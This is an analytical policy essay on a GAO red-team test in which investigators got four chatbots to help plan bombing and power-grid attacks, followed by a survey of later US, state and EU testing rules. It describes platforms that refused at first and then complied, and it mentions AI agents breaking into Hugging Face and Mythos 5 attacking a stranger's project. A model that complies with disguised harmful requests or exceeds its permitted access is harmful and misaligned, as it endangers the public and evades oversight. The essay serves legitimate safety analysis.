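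The same table uses a single row to record whether a platform denied requests, removed information or suspended the account. All four platforms are marked "yes", which hides large differences. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that both platforms in the explosives scenario refused at first and then complied. One platform in the grid scenario refused to help acquire materials but later helped. Both grid platforms also deleted some of the information they had already given the investigators.

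IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that a platform suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Material also disappeared from chat histories, and the GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safety measures or errors. Neither the suspension nor the deletions would have stopped an attacker, who would already have read the answers. A late suspension could still be useful if the company also warned the police in time, but the GAO's test could not measure that because nobody was going to carry out an attack.

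The GAO called the plans "largely viable". Its investigators checked them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. In an interview the GAO published, Kevin Walsh, one of the report's two named authors, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

The plans also had mistakes. One proposed date did not match any scheduled event, and maps put roads in the wrong place. Site visits showed that high walls blocked the view of some targets, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The GAO also changed some of its checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction.

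The GAO's evidence supports some of its claims about viability better than others. The GAO said it assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed, and its checks are good enough for that. But its table also lists the information from every platform as "sufficient to plan and execute an attack." This claim is harder to support because the investigators left some instructions untested and found errors in others. An attacker might correct a bad map by visiting the site once, but might also fail because of a mistake in a step that the investigators didn't check.

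### One trial for each platform

Anthropic pointed out that the GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance, and the GAO agreed. One successful bypass is still enough to show that a safeguard can fail, though it gives almost no information about how often.

An investigator working as the GAO's did would succeed against a given platform with some probability *p*. After one success in a single trial, the exact 95 percent interval for *p* runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. The interval excludes values of *p* that would make the observed result too unlikely, with a limit of 2.5 percent at each end. The chance of success in one trial is *p* itself, so values below 2.5 percent are excluded. The interval extends to 100 percent because success would be certain if *p* were that high.

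With *n* successes in *n* trials, the lower limit is the value of *p* for which *pⁿ* = 0.025:

| Result | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |
| 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 36 of 36 | 90% to 100% |

The GAO succeeded on all four platforms. If the four trials were independent, the third row applies to the average success rate across the platforms, even if some are much weaker than others. The chance of four successes is the product of the four rates, which for any given average is largest when the rates are equal. If the average were below 40 percent, the chance of four successes would therefore be less than 2.5 percent.

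But the trials were probably not independent, since one office ran all of them using common techniques. In the extreme case, a technique works on all four platforms or on none, so the four successes provide no more evidence than one and the lower limit falls back to 2.5 percent. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. I put more weight on the investigators needing only one attempt per platform than on any of these percentages, but that is still evidence about these investigators, not about the average criminal.

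A trial also means a whole campaign, with hours of work and possibly hundreds of prompts, so even a 100 percent success rate would not mean that a platform answers every harmful question. If the investigators could continue until they succeeded, some success was nearly guaranteed, and the informative result is that they succeeded on each platform in less than 12 hours.

### Uplift over a search engine

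Anthropic's other, more serious objection was that the GAO never measured how far the same people would have got without a chatbot, and so could not measure uplift. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic doubted that the test had shown chatbots to be any better than a web search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be worthwhile, but replied that it had not set out to measure how much time AI saves.

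That answer would be enough if the GAO had claimed only that the chatbots gave out information they should have refused. But its stated aim was to describe how people can use AI to "exacerbate national security risks", and it is hard to know whether a tool makes a risk worse without some idea of the risk when people don't use it. The GAO also conceded that the details were "not novel" and that many were on the internet, but wrote that plans which could have taken weeks or months "were instead completed in hours" with AI. The figure of hours came from the test, but the weeks or months were an estimate that the GAO had no comparison group to support.

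The estimate may still be right. Someone using a search engine has to work out what to look for, judge which pages are reliable and fit the pieces together, and a chatbot does much of this. The GAO also noted that the platforms could raise ideas that basic research would not easily have turned up. Those ideas would most help a beginner who doesn't know what he is missing.

However, the 12 hours don't include the time the GAO spent checking the plans. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), and investigators needed site visits and experts to find the errors. Much of the audit was spent on other work, such as choosing the scenarios and writing the report. But an attacker without access to experts would have to do some checking or accept the risk of failure, and either would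 make the time saved less than "weeks to hours" suggests.

Two hypothetical cases show why the GAO's result is little help in estimating uplift. In the first, 80 percent of people finish a workable plan with a chatbot and 75 percent finish one with a search engine, so the uplift is 5 percentage points. In the second, 80 percent finish with a chatbot and only 5 percent with a search engine, so the uplift is 75 points. The GAO tested only the chatbot, and the success rate with a chatbot is 80 percent in both cases, so more trials of the same kind would not have distinguished them.

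A controlled comparison would randomly assign people with no relevant expertise to two groups and give both the same task and time limit. One group could use the internet but no AI, with the search engine's AI answers switched off, and the other could use the internet and a chatbot as sold. Experts would grade the plans using criteria fixed in advance, without knowing which group had produced them. The uplift would be the difference between the groups' shares of workable plans, and the difference in time taken would test the GAO's claim about speed.

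A study like this can be small if the effect is as big as the GAO believes. Suppose there are four people in each group, and everyone with a chatbot finishes within 12 hours while nobody without one does. If the chatbot made no difference, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that the four who finished were the four with chatbots. Detecting a smaller effect takes far more people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 percent in the share who finish, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs about 90 people in each group. If each person spends 12 hours on the task, that is over 2,000 hours in total.

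Asking 90 members of the public to plan a bombing poses an obvious ethical problem. Researchers could use staff with security clearance and lock away the results, though they would not be typical novices. Or researchers could set a harmless task of similar difficulty, but it would not trigger the safeguards, so they would have to measure separately how often novices get past the safeguards and combine the two results. This method is clumsy but probably good enough to distinguish a 5-point uplift from a 75-point one.

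In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic compared its model with rival models and concluded that the jailbreak had added almost nothing. In its objection to the GAO, it used internet searches as the baseline. Internet searches are the right baseline for judging whether chatbots in general make attacks easier, but rival models are a better one for deciding whether to withdraw a single chatbot, because an attacker can switch to another, including an open-weight model whose refusals he can remove. The GAO tested no open-weight Chinese models, so its test doesn't show whether stronger safeguards on the four American platforms would stop a determined attacker or only send him elsewhere.

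### Which details came from ChatGPT

OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and the GAO's own analysis. The complaint was reasonable, since MeriTalk reports that the investigators put the plans together from the platforms' responses and also drew on outside sources and their own experience. The GAO does not mention this when it says each platform took less than 12 hours "to generate the attack plans".

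The GAO referred OpenAI to information in its methodology and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. It added that it had set out to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. This answer is reasonable up to a point, since a real attacker would also have some knowledge and look things up. But an investigator learns very little when a chatbot repeats a detail from the question in tidier form, and a reader of the finished plan could easily credit that detail to the chatbot.

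The GAO could settle this without publishing anything dangerous. It has the conversations, so it could list the important details in each plan, mark whether each first came from the investigator or the platform, and publish only the totals. A plan in which 35 of 40 details came from the platform would be much more worrying than one in which 10 did.

In its own analysis of the test, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and, according to FedScoop, said that three fell short of its policies, or just under 1 percent if the three were among the 325. Walsh was probably describing the same review when he said that one company had discussed more than 300 prompts with the GAO. He said the company had classed about a third of the results as harmless answers, a third as refusals, and a third as attempts to steer the user towards something safer. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?"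 he said, but he added that his team had still got the information it wanted.

Both sides can be right, because OpenAI counted responses and the GAO counted completed plans. A failure rate of 1 percent is good for a product that answers hundreds of millions of questions, but an attacker may need only a few bad answers. Counting responses could also miss the harm that comes from combining them. Much of the planning for an attack consists of ordinary questions about travel, dates and places, and a company that judges each answer separately would correctly pass most of them. The harmful combination is easier to recognise in a whole conversation, but harder if the user spreads the questions over several conversations.

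OpenAI then reran the requests behind the 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that Astra generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives, and that it refused the prompts behind all three bad responses. IBTimes UK notes that this was the company's own assessment, which nobody verified in the report.

The replay is weak evidence even if OpenAI did it carefully. The investigators wrote their questions in response to what the older model had just told them. If Astra refused a request, an attacker would try something else instead of continuing with questions written for its predecessor. To find out whether Astra is harder to misuse, someone as persistent as the GAO's investigators would need to spend another 12 hours questioning it.

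The three prompts were also chosen because they had already worked once. Chatbots don't always give the same answer twice, so the old model might have refused some of them on a second try. If each prompt worked half the time, even the old model would refuse all three in one replay out of eight. Replaying the prompts many times on both models would show how much of the change was real. This problem has less effect on the overall shift towards refusals across 325 requests, because most of those requests were not chosen for having worked.

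### Older models and later improvements

All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. Google noted that the GAO had tested earlier models. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson made the same point to ABC News and said the company had made considerable safety improvements since then, including in its GPT-6 models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had improved "every layer" of its technology.

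The GAO acknowledged that its results covered only the versions available at the time of testing. It expected the companies to keep refining their safeguards, but concluded that "in its current state, this technology can potentially be dangerous". The evidence for that conclusion was about six months old when it was published. OpenAI had by then released a new generation of ChatGPT, so the GAO had not tested the latest generation of at least one of the four chatbots.

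Still, the companies can make this objection to any test of a product they keep updating, and a careful government report will nearly always come out after the next model. They also published no evidence with their letters that outsiders could use to confirm the improvements. Gray Swan's December results on chemical and biological weapons are a better guide to the newer models, but they cover single attempts, which are easier to resist than a long conversation.

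The GAO could answer the objection by repeating the exercise. Its four tests took less than 48 hours of prompting in total, and it already has the scenarios, the experts and all but the suspended account. Most of the work in 2026 went into setting up the test and checking the plans. If the GAO tested each major new model and published only whether the test succeeded and how long it took, readers could see whether safeguards were improving.

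SpaceXAI also objected to the accounts the GAO used. It moderates different kinds of users differently, and it said that paid American accounts like the GAO's carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. The investigators may therefore have met looser rules on Grok than other users would. But an attacker in the United States can buy a subscription too. Payment makes him easier to trace, which is some reason to trust paying customers more, but tracing mostly helps after he has acted.

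Anthropic told the GAO that it could not verify the findings. In an October 2026 letter, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, asked for "any additional detail" that would help it reproduce the results and possibly strengthen its safeguards. The GAO's tests were months old by then. The request is fair, and CAISI set a good precedent in 2025 when it reported the ChatGPT Agent flaws to OpenAI at once. Giving each company the full record of its own test carries little risk, since the company's servers produced half of it, and would make it harder for the company to say later that it couldn't check the findings.

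The companies disagree with Walsh, and to some extent with one another, about whether better safeguards could solve the problem. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be acceptable in another context, but this works only if the intent is apparent. Walsh said that working out the motive behind a question "is currently beyond this technology", but SpaceXAI claimed that its models now refuse requests with criminal intent "even when that intent is hidden".

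That claim needs independent evidence, and evidence about other models gives some reason to doubt it. GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. A model can do better by looking for patterns across a long conversation. But a user who hides a harmful purpose over many messages may ask questions very similar to those of a novelist doing research, so a model that refuses such users will sometimes refuse novelists too.

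Anthropic said that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. That is sound engineering, but the GAO's investigators still got what they wanted despite whichever layers were active on each platform. Homeland Security News Wire argues that further protection has to come from outside the chatbot, and that the importance of the failure depends on those other defences, most of which are unfinished. Someone with a plan still has to get materials and reach a target without being noticed. The GAO did not carry out an attack, so its test did not measure how often those later steps would fail.

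### Senator Hassan's hearings

The GAO usually recommends fixes to the federal agencies it reviews, but it made no recommendations this time because, Walsh explained, it had reviewed private companies' products. He called what to do next "almost a society or a civilization question". In practice, the next step is now mainly up to Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who had requested the report as the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee. She is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

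On the day of the release, Hassan said that the AI threat to public safety was "no longer theoretical" and that without action by Congress, a major attack planned with AI was a matter of "when – not if". She also said a terrorist could log on to an AI platform and have a concrete plan for a deadly attack in less than 12 hours.

The report gives the last of these claims fair support, but the testers were professional investigators posing as novices, and they added their own material to the plans. Her prediction that an attack is certain to come goes well beyond the findings. The GAO tested only the four chatbots. To estimate the chance of an attack, it would also have needed to know how many people want to carry one out, how many of them lack only a plan, and how often police stop them. She may still be right to act, since even a small rise in the chance of a mass-casualty attack can justify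 a good deal of precaution.

Hassan announced that one of the committee's first hearings would address AI's risk to homeland security and critical infrastructure, and that the committee would prioritize legislation. She wants stronger safeguards before models go on sale, regular updates afterwards, and reporting of illegal activity to law enforcement. She has also raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release.

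The reporting requirement fits the GAO's evidence well, because the one known suspension came after the test ended. By then, closing the account could not keep the information from the user, but a call to the police might still have prevented an attack. The rule would need a sensible threshold for reporting. About a third of the hundreds of responses OpenAI reviewed were harmless, and a company that faced penalties for failing to report could report novelists and chemistry students along with the few people who meant harm.

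A hearing could also clear up some of the factual disputes. The committee could ask the GAO how many of the important details came from the investigators, and ask Anthropic and OpenAI what their own records show. It could also ask the GAO how it arrived at its estimate of "weeks or months". If experts guessed, the committee could request a controlled comparison before writing a law that depends on the size of the uplift.

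## What the disputes changed in law and in pre-release testing

The United States will still have no federal law requiring anyone to test a frontier model before release when Senator Hassan opens her hearings. In 2026 the Trump administration produced an executive order, a framework for cyber tests and an accord with six companies, all of them voluntary. New York and the European Union have binding rules, but both adopted them before most of the disputes began. The influence of the disputes is more visible in bills that Congress hasn't passed.

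The rules differ in who may test a model, who sees the result and who decides when the developer disagrees:

| Rule | Who tests | Who sees the result | Who decides in a disagreement | Link to a contested finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | Security agencies, if the developer agrees | The government, and developers "as appropriate" | The developer | None shown |
| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires | The company and its board | The company | Followed incidents, not a contested finding |
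| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The public sees safety plans, the state gets incident reports | A court, if the state sues | None, signed in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission, under confidentiality rules | The Commission, then the EU courts | None, adopted in 2024 |

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners".

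Under the order, the month comes before the partners get the model, though AP described it as a month before public release. The public may have to wait longer, or may never get the model, as with Mythos 5.

A developer can refuse at every stage. It doesn't have to ask whether its model is covered, hand the model over or let the government help choose its partners. If it takes part, the order provides for protection of its confidential information and intellectual property. The order states that it authorises no compulsory licensing or preclearance. However, it contains no procedure for a developer to dispute the NSA's assessment of its model, and it creates no rights enforceable in court.

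An earlier draft would have allowed the government 90 days. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, notes that some industry officials wanted 14. The other notable change added the commerce secretary to the officials the security agencies must consult. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration withdrew the draft after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the signing. A consultant quoted by PPC Land attributes the delay to objections from industry, including David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI. This is one outsider's account, but the change to a shorter period is consistent with it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the signed order an important step.

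No contested finding has been shown to have prompted the order. Cooper and colleagues connect it to reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws at scale. The government may also have had a result of its own. Later in June, an official told AP that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours during an exercise with intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner had said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the official cautioned that finding a flaw within hours doesn't mean it can be exploited that quickly. AP doesn't date the exercise and the order doesn't mention it, so its influence is plausible but unproven. The Fable 5 directive came ten days after the order, so it can't have been the prompt.

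The directive made it harder for developers to refuse to take part in the order's voluntary process. A legal commentary on Mondaq had suggested that participation might be close to compulsory in practice, because staying out would risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage. Officials reportedly regarded Fable 5 as the first test of the order, and they used other legal means to take it offline when they were unhappy with Anthropic's response. Developers can still refuse to submit a model under the order, but after June their lawyers would probably advise against it.

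### The August framework and open-weight models

The White House had finished the framework by 4 August, when officials met developers to discuss it. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) reported that officials had not published the text and expected to keep the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models classified. Officials had not explained how they would report findings or what a developer must do about a problem. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) found no plan to release the details.

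A developer can therefore disagree with the NSA without anyone outside knowing. This makes public disputes less likely but doesn't improve the findings. A vendor may also be unable to tell customers the test results. But Kumesh Aroomoogan, who runs the software company ZeroDrift, told PYMNTS in *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* that once one bank asks whether a model went through federal testing, the question will appear in every vendor's security questionnaire. If he is right, customers will press developers to take part in tests whose results the customers may not be able to see.

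The summer's incidents preceded the framework but did not cause it. The June order had already set a deadline of 1 August when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The incidents may have influenced the details, but this is impossible to check without the framework's text.

At the August meeting, officials told companies that the tests would not include open-weight models, according to two Reuters sources cited by PYMNTS. The June order does not contain this exception and bases coverage on a model's hacking ability. PYMNTS argues that the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models undercut the exception. That argument is weak because those models were closed, and the framework already covers closed models.

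A better objection is that testing before release matters most for open weights, because the developer can't fix or withdraw copies people have already downloaded. Officials have given no public reason for the exception. Chinese developers are unlikely to submit their models to the NSA, and CAISI can test those models once they are online, but that is no reason to exempt the American companies that also release open-weight models. The exception could encourage the riskier kind of release, since a developer could avoid a month's review by publishing the weights. The effect is probably small for now, because few companies would give away their best product to save a month.

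### The White House Accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four points covering internal controls, staff with the power to enforce them, outside evaluation, and review by an independent committee of each company's board. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing".

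CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the same date.

Each company chooses its own auditor and can presumably replace one it dislikes. The same is true of financial auditors, but they have legal duties and a regulator. Nothing announced under the Accord gives AI auditors either. The 3 December milestones include no duty to publish an auditor's findings, so a developer that disagrees with a report can shelve it unless its own board objects. OpenAI's November agreements with its embedded evaluators are better on publication, at least for Apollo, which will publish two reports.

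It is also unclear who would notice if a company broke a promise. Trump created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Nothing then gave it a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* Its members took part in the December meeting, so they do follow the companies' progress. The force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI, and will look at how companies report incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

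Of the three federal measures, the Accord is most plausibly a response to the summer's events. Duball links it to the series of cyber incidents, especially the attack on Hugging Face. The companies also promised controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents had done. But OpenAI had disclosed its own part in the attack, and nobody disputed that the attack had happened. The points METR and OpenAI disagreed on seem not to have influenced the Accord.

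*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. That seems fair, since internal controls are useful even if outsiders cannot enforce them, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the agreement as only a start. But the Accord would not have helped outsiders judge any of the disputes so far.

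### Bills in Congress

Proposals for compulsory testing became more detailed during the autumn. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

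By early December there were at least five more specific proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. The American AI Security Act comes from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
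| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator, which must approve each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The NSA, through recommendations the developer must generally follow |
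| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer objects to relying on private testers because they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His bill gives the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. This protects companies from an endless review, but an understaffed NSA would let models through unexamined.

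Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not have acted by letter in the Fable 5 case. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

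Under the draft, the department would probably have lost in court on the public evidence about Amazon's jailbreak. If weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic claimed, withdrawing Fable 5 would have prevented very little damage. The department might have had better secret evidence, but it would have had to show it to a judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a threshold this high, and the draft is best read as the initial negotiating position of a company that had been subject to government action. Requiring the department to go before a judge still has merit, whoever proposed it.

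Gottheimer's review would have taken place before Fable 5's launch, which is a better time to find a problem. It might still have missed this one, as the extensive pre-launch testing apparently did.

The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which could matter in a case like Hugging Face, where the main attacker was a research model that OpenAI had never released. The requirement could have helped there only if "internal deployment" includes running a model in a cyber evaluation. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and OpenAI would be an obvious defendant after Hugging Face. Liability would be harder to assign for the British test in July, because UK AISI was running Mythos 5 with the classifiers off when the model attacked a stranger's project.

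CAISI would also gain the power to limit how fast a company's models improve and to require human oversight, so the agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three bills they compare, and the only bipartisan one, but point out that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The American AI Security Act, which is not among the three, is also bipartisan, since Lawler, a Republican, introduced it with Gottheimer, a Democrat.

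It is hard to prove that the disputes led to any of these bills. The SAFE AI Act's provisions on liability and internal use closely fit the summer's incidents, but its sponsors could have had other reasons for them. Gottheimer announced his bill on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November, eight days before the GAO released its report, so the report can't have been the cause. Hassan has most openly tied her plans to a contested finding, but she had asked the GAO for the report, so she was presumably already worried.

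None of these bills is close to becoming law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of legislation uncertain. Trump opposes federal AI legislation. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, so even if every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, it would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

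### State laws

States had begun to regulate frontier developers before the federal disputes of 2026. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that New York and California had already passed a series of laws. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer makes the initial judgement that an incident has occurred, but it can't refuse to report one because it disagrees with outsiders about how serious the incident is. The act doesn't give New York a body like UK AISI that tests models itself.

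Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, though no contested finding is known to have prompted the requirement. Annual audits can cover a developer's practices but are too infrequent to cover each model. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than six months of 2026, so an annual auditor would have missed whole generations of models.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with auditors. As introduced in February 2025, SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report misconduct by auditors. Registration helps keep auditors independent only if somebody investigates the complaints. The protection in lawsuits gives developers a reason to seek certification, but also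 to look for the most lenient certifier. Both bills were introduced before the disputes of 2026 and before the press revealed that NIST was withholding its red-teaming report.

State laws have influenced the federal debate more than it has influenced them. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's draft uses language from California's recent AI laws, although it would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incidents. According to Lau and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three bills they examined would displace stronger state laws. This is a big change from the Senate's September draft.

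Lawsuits may test disputed facts better than audits do. Duball describes a California class action over the Hugging Face attack, in which the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot use the agents' autonomy as a defence. If the case survives the early motions, each side can demand the other's records. Those records could include the internal messages about early warnings that METR and Redwood had no mandate to examine.

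### The European Union

The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's documents give too little information to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk (a large-scale danger from the most capable models). The office can appoint independent experts for this, and can request access to the model through the developer's ordinary interface or access to the source code.

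A developer can refuse access under the American order, but the Commission can fine a developer that denies access or gives misleading information. For the largest developers, the limit is 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

In return, the developer gets procedural rights that Anthropic lacked in June. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Before requesting changes to a model, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Fable 5 dispute ended in roughly this way, with a new classifier and a list of promises, but European law would have provided for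 such a settlement from the start.

Outsiders gain less from the European rules than developers do. The EU AI Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information and doesn't require the AI Office to publish a full evaluation. An outsider might therefore learn that the Commission had fined a company but not learn enough to repeat the test.

None of the disputes prompted the Commission's enforcement powers. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act and set the date for its enforcement, before NIST's red-teaming event in Virginia that October. The disputes may still affect how the Commission uses these powers.

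In November France joined Canada and four other countries in the voluntary "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. BetaKit says it is not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

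### The case for and against compulsory testing

The best argument for compulsory testing is that voluntary testing is least reliable when it matters most, because a developer that has cut corners has more reason than others to keep testers away. Companies competing to release models will also sometimes rush testing, whatever their published policies. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on company emails showing that OpenAI's executives had called for faster testing of a model months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the testing then lacked appropriate security checks.

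Outsiders are also finding it harder to assess models without the developer's help. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful. Her organisation exists to promote audits and wants them to be compulsory for all frontier developers, but Mythos 5's invalid excuses for attacking real people are good evidence for her point.

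Sacks and other White House advisers objected that heavy testing could slow deployment, according to the Hindustan Times article. If America's lead over China is about four months, as NIST estimated for GLM-5.3, releasing every American model one month later would cut the lead to about three months, assuming Chinese models kept to their schedule. A 60-day review, the maximum in Gottheimer's bill, would cut it to about two months, and the 90-day review in the draft order would cut it to about one.

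That is a serious loss, but it doesn't accumulate. Delaying every model by a month shortens the lead by one month in total, not one month per model. The estimate also assumes that Chinese developers gain nothing from American releases. If they train on the output of American models, as the White House says Moonshot did with Kimi K3, delaying the American release delays them too. The developer can also keep working on its next model during the review, so the lead in research may not shrink at all. Sacks's warning is a good argument against a long or open-ended review, but a much weaker one against a 30-day review with a firm deadline.

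A more troubling objection is that an administration that can block a release can use that power against a company it dislikes or in favour of one it likes. Officials had been fighting with Anthropic for months before they took Fable 5 offline, and they never published their evidence. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have needed the government's approval to release the model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which is a reason for Congress to be careful about how it does so.

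Testing can also give false comfort. Rohan Kodialam, the head of Sphinx AI, told PYMNTS that a model's capabilities and a company's control over it are different problems. A developer could still run a model that passed the NSA's hacking benchmark with a badly monitored internet connection. Any compulsory programme would have to meet the standard that UK AISI missed in July, since a government that tests every frontier model will run many more dangerous experiments than it does now.

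These objections apply more strongly to compulsory approval than to compulsory access. Congress could require developers to give CAISI or the NSA each major model for a fixed period, and require the agency to publish a summary with the developer's reply attached. The government would need a judge's permission to block a release, except for a few days in an emergency. The developer would see the evidence against its model, and the public would know what the two sides disagreed about.

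Such a scheme would also cost money. CAISI already evaluates many models, so it could probably test every major American one. But its budget is small, and developers would have good reason to complain about a compulsory review if the reviewers were too few to finish on time or too inexperienced to understand their findings.

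## What is known about the effect on public trust

Large majorities of Americans want outside safety tests of AI models, but far fewer trust the bodies that might run them. This was already true before the disputes of summer 2026. It is harder to say whether the disputes changed public opinion, because pollsters mostly asked new questions each time. The questions they repeated were about AI in general, not who should judge its safety.

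### Whom people trust to judge AI safety

Independent experts do well when pollsters offer them as an answer. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72 percent of adults said independent experts should test AI systems before release. Only 48 percent said the government should, and 37 percent said each company should. (People could evidently choose more than one.)

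Anthropic (2026) commissioned a much larger survey, in which YouGov asked 51,993 people in November and December 2025 whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Forty-three percent said they trusted independent experts, 20 percent the federal government and 15 percent AI companies, the lowest share for any institution on the list. Anthropic has a stake in the subject, but there is little reason to suspect the result, because it is unflattering to AI companies like Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also found that people ranked scientific bodies and regulators above technology companies.

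A Fox News poll in December 2025 seems to contradict this, because voters' most popular choice to oversee AI was the technology industry (28 percent). But Fox didn't offer independent experts as an option, and it split government into the states (26 percent), Congress (24 percent) and the president (11 percent), which together make 61 percent. *AI Toplines* (2026), from AIPI, a pollster that leans towards regulation, found almost the same split in June when it offered only two choices, government-led or company-led safety standards.

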